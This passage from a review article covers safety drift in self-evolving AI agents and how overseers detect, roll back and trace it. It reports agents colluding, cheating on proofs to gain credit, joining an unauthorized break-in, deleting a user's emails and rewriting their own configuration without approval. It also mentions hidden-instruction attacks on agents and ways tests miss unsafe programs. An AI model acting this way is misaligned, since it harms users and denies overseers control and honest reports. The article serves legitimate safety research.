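The tool tests came in pairs. For example, an agent might first write a tool that unpacks compressed files, then need to unpack a file rigged to overwrite parts of the system. On average across eight models, the tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. A reviewer who inspected each tool when the agent wrote it would therefore miss almost half of the problems.

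Agents were also bad at spotting malicious code that the researchers had hidden in popular software projects. The best of six models refused 7% of the 371 rigged projects, and the two worst refused only one each. This is a serious weakness, but it isn't drift, because an agent could make the same mistake before it had changed itself at all.

The workflow result is the strangest, because the new workflow looks harmless. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to raise its coding score, and ended up with three separate attempts at each problem, followed by a step that picks an answer. Shao and colleagues found that this last step could favor a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. Suppose that each attempt refuses a harmful request 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and that the last step picks a refusal only when it has nothing else. The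 agent then refuses

$$0.363^3\approx 4.8\%$$

of harmful requests, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Real attempts at the same request probably resemble one another, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it illustrates how a system can become much less safe while the model inside it stays exactly the same.

### Why safety might wear away

Shao and colleagues suggest three causes, which they present as hypotheses:

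- Safety training may be shallow, because developers usually add it late, and later changes may easily undo it.
- Agents may trust their own past experience and material from the internet too much.
- Repeated feedback may strengthen an agent's focus on finishing the task and pleasing the user, until it neglects safety.

One result fits the second hypothesis. When the researchers told agents to treat their memories as references rather than rules, unsafe answers in the customer test fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. However, a reminder to think independently might help whatever the cause. Separating the three causes would require an experiment that varies one while holding the others constant.

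Which hypothesis is right matters for open-ended systems. The third cause might affect them less, because a system without an objective has no task to focus on too narrowly. The other two would apply just as much, since such a system probably runs on an ordinary language model and learns from its own history.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that have learned a rule and then find that breaking it is rewarded. An agent can learn this from its own experience, or the lesson can spread through a group as agents copy each other's successes. During the tests, the agents changed only because each prompt included a record of earlier choices and rewards, and none of them retrained themselves.

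In the single-agent experiment, agents solved math problems either by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which cost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool cost 0.5 units more, so on an easy problem it was worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least

$$\frac{0.5}{1.2}\approx 42\text{ percentage points}$$

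On a hard problem, 10 points were enough. A sensible agent would usually skip the tool on easy problems and use it on hard ones.

Han and colleagues gave the agents easy problems and then tested them on hard ones. Two of the agents had extra training to use the tool. One learned from pairs of good and bad answers (a method called DPO), and the other learned from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO).

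| Agent | Tool use at first | After five rounds | Accuracy at first | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

All four agents used the tool less and got more problems wrong. The two with extra training started out more accurate than plain Qwen3-4B and ended up slightly less accurate. Small differences mean little, though, because accuracy varied a lot between rounds. The DPO agent fell to 43% after two rounds and was back at 52% after three.

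These agents lost only a useful habit. A few easy successes were enough to weaken it, but a refusal to help poison someone might be much harder to weaken.

The group experiment comes closer to real misconduct. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. If $p$ is the chance that a colluder's gamble succeeds, colluding pays on average when

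$$1.2p+0.8(1-p)>1,\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.5$$

An agent's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, and a single success can change that expectation.

When success required four colluders, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. If the agents had decided independently, the chance that at least four of the eight colluded would have been:

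| Agents | Share that colluded at first | Chance of at least four colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.8% | 98% |
| DPO | 57.1% | 78% |
| GRPO | 35.7% | 31% |

So even the better training method would leave almost a one-in-three chance of an early success, which can be enough to lead the whole group to collude. In one run with GRPO agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts tended to fail, and collusion often nearly disappeared. Testing each agent alone wouldn't have shown an overseer whether collusion would spread or fade.

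Training held up better in a bargaining game, where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly moved the number in the wrong direction, while agents with DPO training rarely did. Han and colleagues conclude that current training offers limited protection, but their results suggest that the amount of protection depends a lot on the situation.

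All of these games have explicit payoffs. Agents in a system with no objective could still copy one another, but they would have to choose what to copy on some other basis, such as which behaviors get a reaction.

Copying has also happened in much larger groups. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical conjectures found a way to get credit without a real proof. The trick spread within half an hour despite the researchers' written ban on cheating, while about a quarter of the agents began auditing, boycotting or complaining. These agents had a fixed task as well as the ban. In a group with neither, the agents that objected would have had no rule to point to.

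*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, so the incident is better evidence of unplanned coordination than of gradual drift.

### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the misevolution study, repeated its memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. They report the results below in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The four middle columns show the percentage of unsafe answers without and with stored experience. The last two show how often an agent reused its own tool unsafely and how often it accepted a software project with malicious code.

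| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Unsafe reuse | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 24 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 40 | 86 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 44 | 94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 | 56 | 95 |
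| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 32 | 88 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 | 44 | 93 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 | 48 | 94 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 | 40 | 88 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 | 52 | 89 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 | 52 | 82 |

In customer service, 10 of the 11 models went from almost no unsafe answers to at least 90% unsafe. In sales, about half of the answers were already unsafe without any stored experience, so a large part of that column isn't drift. The scores are also coarse, because each of the four fields has only about ten of the 40 cases, and a single case can move a score by 10 points.

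Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in the memory test, so this kind of drift is avoidable. But it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases and accepted 86% of the malicious projects. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent that stays safe under one kind of self-modification will stay safe under another.

Liu and colleagues also report that both tool scores were zero before the agents began to evolve. Those zeros are a weak baseline, because an agent can't unsafely reuse tools it hasn't stored or accept a malicious project if it never fetches outside code. The memory columns make a fairer comparison, since the agents faced the same customers before and after evolving.

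Reminders to be careful had uneven effects. They cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder than without it. A reminder lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of accepting malicious code from 86% to 3%, but Doubao's only from 88% to 83%.

### A social network for agents

The agents in all these tests had a task. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is closer to a system with no objective. Many of its members run on OpenClaw. Nobody gives them a common task, although they can collect votes from each other. Within days of the forum's opening, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

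If agents had come up with this by themselves, it would be a striking case of drift. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tested whether they had by looking at the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents wake up at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation for each agent, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap:

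$$\mathrm{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as under human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

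The method may count too many agents as human-influenced, since an agent that wakes every four hours but only sometimes posts will also have irregular gaps. A shutdown of the site provided some evidence for the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the agents that people were actively using should have returned first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular timing.

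Even an agent that posts by itself may be following its owner's wishes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that determine what an agent believes, how it talks and which topics it joins. That makes alarming surveys of the posts hard to interpret. *Form Without Function* (2026), for instance, mentions a study that found widespread anti-human sentiment on Moltbook and rated the platform's risk as critical. Some of those agents may have said what their owners wanted, which wouldn't be drift.

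Bad ideas may also spread less easily on Moltbook than in the collusion game. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that individual agents hardly adapted to the agents they talked to. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) found that about 18.4% of posts contained language urging other agents to act, and *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that riskier instructions drew more replies that enforced norms. But the posts alone don't show whether those replies stopped any agents from following the instructions.

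Liu and colleagues directly tested whether time on Moltbook makes an agent less safe. They left OpenClaw agents there for 48 hours. Each agent could rewrite its "SOUL" file, a text file that describes its character and rules. Agents running on stronger models changed this file, while those on weaker models read the posts but did not change it. Agents that started with strict security rules mostly kept them.

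The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each model 30 times, using web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Every model resisted at least as well as before. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 on the most vulnerable model, from 7 to 4 on another, and by one on each of the other two.

Of the experiments here, this one is the most relevant to systems without an objective, because no benchmark steered the agents' changes. Unlike the others, it found an improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute this to what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. A forum full of tips for getting refunds might have had the opposite effect. All four models received the same agent's file, so the result reflects only one agent's 48 hours.

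### Must an isolated group of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for the stronger claim that a group of agents can't keep improving itself in complete isolation from human input and stay as safe as it was at the start.

Write $\pi^*$ for an ideal standard of safe behavior and $\Theta_t$ for the state of all the agents after round $t$. In an isolated group, each state depends only on the one before it, so the agents can't learn anything new about the standard. In the language of information theory,

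$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $I$ measures how much the agents' state reveals about the standard. It is like copying a document after losing the original. A copy of a copy can't contain more of the original than the copy it came from.

But the inequality uses "less than or equal to", so it allows the amount of safety information to stay the same forever. A group that passed on its safety rules word for word would satisfy the inequality without losing any of that information.

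To show that information is actually lost, Wang, Li and colleagues need a further step, which concerns sampling. In each round, the agents train on a limited number of their own outputs, and behavior that doesn't appear among those outputs gets no reinforcement. Suppose that an agent has to refuse a request for poison once in 10,000 conversations and trains on 1,000 of them. The chance that the training data contains no such refusal is

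$$(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 90\%$$

This is a plausible reason for safety to fade, and it fits the decline in Absolute Zero's models, whose practice problems were all about code. But a behavior can last a long time without reinforcement, so researchers have to measure how quickly it fades.

Moltbook, which Wang, Li and colleagues use as evidence, can't settle whether agents that change themselves drift in practice. People write the agents' instructions, prompt many of the posts and can step in at any time, so the forum is far from isolated. Their argument is most useful as a case for keeping some human input, whether or not a system has an objective.

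### Two failures in everyday use

The two OpenClaw incidents that Sheth and colleagues describe happened outside the laboratory. The agent that deleted its user's emails had an assigned task, and it drifted by breaking the rule to ask first. It broke the rule because the rule had dropped out of its memory, not because a reward had taught it to. The same could happen to a system with no objective, because any agent that runs long enough has to condense or discard some of what it has stored.

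The agent, a personal assistant, directly modified itself by adding instructions to its own configuration file. Like an open-ended system, it did many kinds of tasks and had no overall score that could have dropped and alerted its owner. Its changes were drift because the owner hadn't approved them, whether or not they did any damage.

These two anecdotes show that noticing a change can be harder than judging it, though they are too few to show how often such things happen among hundreds of thousands of users. Comparing the configuration file with the previous day's version would have revealed the new instructions after one night instead of two weeks. But Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents store what they learn in six forms, including logs, program code and skill files, so an overseer who checked only the configuration file could miss a change elsewhere.

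## Once a failure is found, how is it stopped and repaired?

Even if someone had noticed the new instructions in OpenClaw's configuration file, the agent would have kept following them until somebody intervened. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after tests expose a failure in a program that a language model keeps revising. They found that an unsafe program can stay in use for a long time even if it fails the tests in every round and a correct replacement is available.

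### One program and two revisions

The programs in these experiments carry out actions that need current permission, such as writing a file or acting on a user's consent. Each line of programs starts from a founder, an initial program that the researchers know to be correct. In each round, a language model, acting as the editor, writes two revisions of the current program, usually with instructions to reduce the resources it uses. The current program and both revisions then undergo the same tests. A selection rule, such as choosing the program that uses the fewest resources, determines which of the programs that pass runs next.

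Write $w_{g-1}$ for the current program and $A_g$ for the set of programs that pass in round $g$. One simple rule is

$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best program in }A_g & \text{if } A_g \text{ is not empty}\\ w_{g-1} & \text{if } A_g \text{ is empty}\end{cases}$$

If nothing passes, the current program keeps running, although it has just failed the same tests as the revisions.

An overseer of this loop has to decide what to test for, which program to run, which program to edit next, and when to run nothing. Zhang and colleagues varied each decision separately. They called a program unsafe if it took any unauthorized action. They called it fully correct only if it took none and did all the permitted work, so a program that refused everything didn't qualify.

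### A permission that goes out of date

Suppose the founder checks its permission before every action. A check takes 12 units and an action takes 1, so ten actions take 130 units. A revised version saves the answer to its first check. Before each action, it looks up the version number of its permission, which takes 1 unit, and reuses the saved answer if the number hasn't changed. Ten actions now take 12 units for one check, 10 for the lookups and 10 for the actions, or 32 in total.

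This shortcut is safe as long as every withdrawal of permission changes the version number. But suppose the service later lets people pass on their permissions, and Ann lends hers to the agent. If somebody then withdraws Ann's permission, the agent loses its permission too, but its own version number stays the same. The agent therefore carries on, while the founder stops because it asks for permission every time.

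Zhang and colleagues introduced changes like this one in 72 histories, after four rounds of editing. Until then, every program had passed the full set of tests. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to skip permitted work instead, while Qwen3 Coder's programs and all the founders stayed correct. More tests of the old rules wouldn't have helped, because the shortcut worked under those rules.

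### Old scores

The new tests exposed the problem immediately but didn't always stop the unsafe programs. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, another evolutionary system with an archive of scored programs. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its score under the old rules, even though the archive contained a correct one.

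In one history, a program from round 3 had an old score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new rules. The system was still choosing it in round 100, even though correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were already in the archive. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to the program from round 13 before the editor wrote any more code.

Updating the scores reduced the number of unsafe histories from 22 to 0 on the main tests. On independent tests, which combined events in ways the search had not used, it fell from 25 to 3. One of the three remaining programs saved a separate answer for each request but one version number for all of them. If permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the old answer for request B looked current.

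An overseer can apply up-to-date tests to the program that runs, to the program that the editor revises, or to both. Zhang and colleagues compared these options in the 72 histories of the first experiment, with archives added:

| Up-to-date tests for the program being edited | Up-to-date tests for the program that runs | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
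| No | No | 22 | 23 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 23 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the program being edited did not change the final count. The editor could start from safe code and write safe revisions while the system kept running an old program with a high score.

A repaired line of programs can also fail again. In one long history that used up-to-date tests, the selected program was correct on the independent tests in round 20, unsafe in round 63, correct in round 68 and unsafe again in round 93. Both failures came from new code, where the editor had made mistakes that the main tests didn't cover.

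### When nothing passes

Even with up-to-date tests and unchanged rules, an unsafe program can survive if its revisions are no better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases, both revisions also failed the tests. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of these cases, while returning to the founder restored it in all 14.

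That result is almost true by definition, since the founder was correct. But the default rule can do a lot of damage. In 198 longer histories, the researchers counted 346 rounds in which an unsafe program was running after full testing had begun. In every one, that program and both revisions had failed the tests, and the system had kept the program anyway. All but one of these rounds came from Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor would have avoided most of them. But the tests had already detected the failures, so a different rule for what to run would have been enough.

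Returning to an earlier program is safe only if that program passes the current tests. From each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the latest program that had passed all the old tests. Of these programs, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 had other faults. In validated rollback, the system therefore retests earlier programs and runs one that passes.

In another experiment, the researchers added a requirement for a receipt, which made every stored program invalid, including the founder, so the only safe choice was to pause. The editor found a repair within one round in 23 of 24 histories and within two rounds in the other. Pausing therefore lost one round of work in one history, whereas keeping the current program led to one round of unsafe actions.

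Pausing a system is less attractive when stopping it is dangerous. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid, where replacing a bad controller doesn't reverse a blackout that is already spreading. Before anything fails, the overseer of such a system has to prepare a safe way to keep it running.

### Which program to repair

While a safe program runs, the editor can keep working on a better one. It can revise the failed program, which may contain useful improvements, or go back to the founder. Zhang and colleagues compared these two approaches on 42 failed programs from three weaker editors, using the same tests and information about the failures for both. The last column counts the programs selected in all six rounds.

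| Program the editor revises | Program that runs if all fail | Unsafe after six rounds | Fully correct selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed program | Failed program | 14 of 42 | 140 of 252 |
| Founder | Failed program | 1 of 42 | 212 of 252 |
| Failed program | Founder | 0 of 42 | 252 of 252 |

An editor that starts from the failed program must find and remove the fault, while one that starts from the founder only has to avoid adding it again. Most of the difference between the two starting points came from Qwen3 Coder. When revising the failed programs, GPT-5.6 Sol left 0 of 42 unsafe and Sonnet 4.5 left 1 of 42.

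The third row matters most for an overseer because it separates repair from protection. The editor could keep trying to repair the failed program with no time limit, because the founder was running in the meantime.

### What the safeguards cost

In the largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 sets of matched histories for 12 rounds. "Savings" means the average reduction in running costs compared with the founder.

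| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial tests for three rounds, then full tests | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| The same, with a guard that blocks unauthorized actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| The same, with validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The programs in the first row were cheapest partly because many skipped necessary checks. The guard stopped all unauthorized actions but couldn't make a program resume permitted work, so 35 programs still fell short.

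These savings don't include the cost of testing. If each selected program handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvements saved. At 100 batches, the total cost including tests was 35% below the founder's with validated rollback and 37% below with full tests from the start. An open-ended system that makes thousands of artifacts and uses each of them once would be closer to the one-batch case, so its overseers would have to justify testing by the harm it prevents.

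### Undoing more than the code

Going back to an earlier program is simple when only the program has changed, but agents also change settings, files and connections to other software. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that involved modifying the software around a simulated agent. The model completed 478 of them, but 197 of the resulting changes (41%) failed a test of whether the agent could undo them from a range of starting states.

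Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. Its settings now contain only the new limit, so it can't restore the old one unless it recorded it beforehand. If there was no limit before, undoing the change means deleting the setting. Changes to files, and to components that must run in a certain order, are harder to undo. Asking the model to try again did not undo any of the 197 changes, mainly because it lacked the necessary commands. A solver with inside information could undo only 48 of them with the original commands, but 191 with a larger set. Designers can therefore make many changes reversible if they plan for it.

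Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or telling someone a recipe. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes live and controlling them more strictly. It also says people should test rollback in advance, with saved settings, tool versions and memory formats, because an older program may be unable to read memories that a newer one has reorganized.

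A fault can also spread before anyone finds it. An agent may turn a bad memory into a summary, use the summary to write a skill, and share the skill with other agents. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found plenty of work on blocking harmful actions but little evidence on repairing everything derived from a fault. They point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, but anyone claiming recovery has to account for every place the fault could return from. They advise isolating the faulty item, recording what came from it, and only then deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find everything else it affected.

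### Finding the cause

An overseer who knows where a fault came from can look for its other effects, but tracing a fault is difficult even within a single finished task. The method in *FALAT* (2026) looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. It found the right step in 46% of failures in one set of agent logs and 29% in a harder set. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28–31% on another benchmark, compared with 2–4% for a language model that read the whole log.

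Unlike those tasks, an open-ended run may have no wrong answer to work back from, and therefore no obvious "decisive" step. Its later outputs also build on earlier ones. Suppose a system that invents games happened to keep game A and discard game B in its first week, and all its later games descend from A. If a harmful game appears in week ten, the overseer could remove A and run the system again. But this would change almost every later game, so the overseer would learn little about what A contributed from the harmful game's absence. Sheth and colleagues mean this kind of cascade when they call such systems hard to trace.

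Gong and colleagues suggest narrower comparisons, such as starting two copies of the system from the same saved state and letting only one update its memory. If only that copy becomes unsafe, and this happens repeatedly, the memory updates are probably responsible. To find out whether the system or its judge has changed, the overseer can have old and new versions of the judge score the same saved states. After a repair, the system should resume changing itself while the overseer watches for a relapse.

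All of this requires records that somebody decided to keep before the failure:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Parent, source material and exact change | Tracing a fault back to where it entered |
| Version of the rules and tests behind each score | Finding scores that are out of date |
| Rejected candidates and their results | Checking whether selection favors risky changes |
| Saved states, including the random-number generator | Running the system again from an earlier point |
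| Settings and files before each change | Undoing the change |
| Later artifacts that used each artifact | Finding everything that needs repair |

Rejected candidates are easy to overlook, but they can help an overseer find the cause of a failure. Suppose an editor proposes two programs, one that acts harmfully in 10% of tests and one that does so in 30%. If the system always picks the second, selection has raised the rate of harm 10 percentage points above the proposals' average of 20%. An overseer who kept only the winners would see the 30% rate but couldn't tell whether it came from the editor or the selection rule.

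The random-number generator is also easy to forget. OpenEvolve's saved states don't include it, so Zhang and colleagues had to restart it from its original seed when they continued those runs.

Software can in principle record every parent and child perfectly, as *Phylotrack* (2024) does for simulated evolution. But according to *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024), researchers usually delete the records of extinct lines to save memory, and very large simulations may have to reconstruct approximate family trees from the survivors. Incomplete records may be good enough for studying evolution, but an extinct line could be the one that released something harmful. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes recording each self-modification in a permanent log so that people can replay a run up to any point, but nobody has yet tested that design on a self-improving agent.

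An overseer who reports a fault to a self-modifying system has to check that the next version fixes it, and good records help. The Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs include each agent's parent, the failed task that prompted a change, the proposed change and the results. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used them to check whether the changes fixed the failures that had prompted them. Of 145 changes, 12 did, while about 16 would have done so by chance if the failure shown had made no difference. The changes may still have been useful, because the system was looking for general improvements. In a separate experiment, relevant feedback did help one small model repair the failure it was shown.

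### With prohibitions but no goal

Zhang and colleagues obtained their results under favorable conditions. They supplied the rules, announced each change along with new tests, assumed the tests were accurate, and began with founders they knew to be correct. The editors never changed, and the tasks were narrow. In a more realistic test with airline and shop assistants, unauthorized actions did not clearly become more common as the agents evolved.

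The programs in these experiments had a goal, to do all the permitted work, as well as a prohibition on unauthorized actions. Many open-ended systems might have only the prohibition. An overseer could still retest the archive whenever the rules changed, but would learn less from the tests. When the rules changed in the first experiment, 22 of the 72 current programs were unsafe and 29 were fully correct. The other 21 took no unauthorized actions but were faulty in other ways, and without a goal the tests could not have distinguished them from the 29 correct programs.

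Rollback also works fairly well for open-ended systems, because it only needs an earlier version that breaks no rules. However, the overseer couldn't tell how much of value the system lost by going back. Pausing doesn't need a fixed objective either, and it may even be less disruptive in an open-ended search, where often nobody is waiting for the result.

Always editing the founder would suit an open-ended system poorly, because a system that keeps returning to its starting point can't build on its discoveries. In the comparison of up-to-date tests, checking only the program that ran was enough to remove every unsafe program on the main tests, even though the editor sometimes worked from unsafe code. This suggests that a better option could be to let an open-ended system keep an unsafe artifact as a stepping stone but not use it outside a sandbox. This only works for artifacts that do no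 harm while stored.

Detecting the failure is the hardest step to reproduce outside the experiments. There, a failure was a broken rule, and the researchers had written a test for it. But a system might start out inventing puzzles and gradually turn to inventing ways to keep people from putting the puzzles down. If nobody had thought to forbid that, every version would pass the tests, and nothing would trigger a rollback or a pause.
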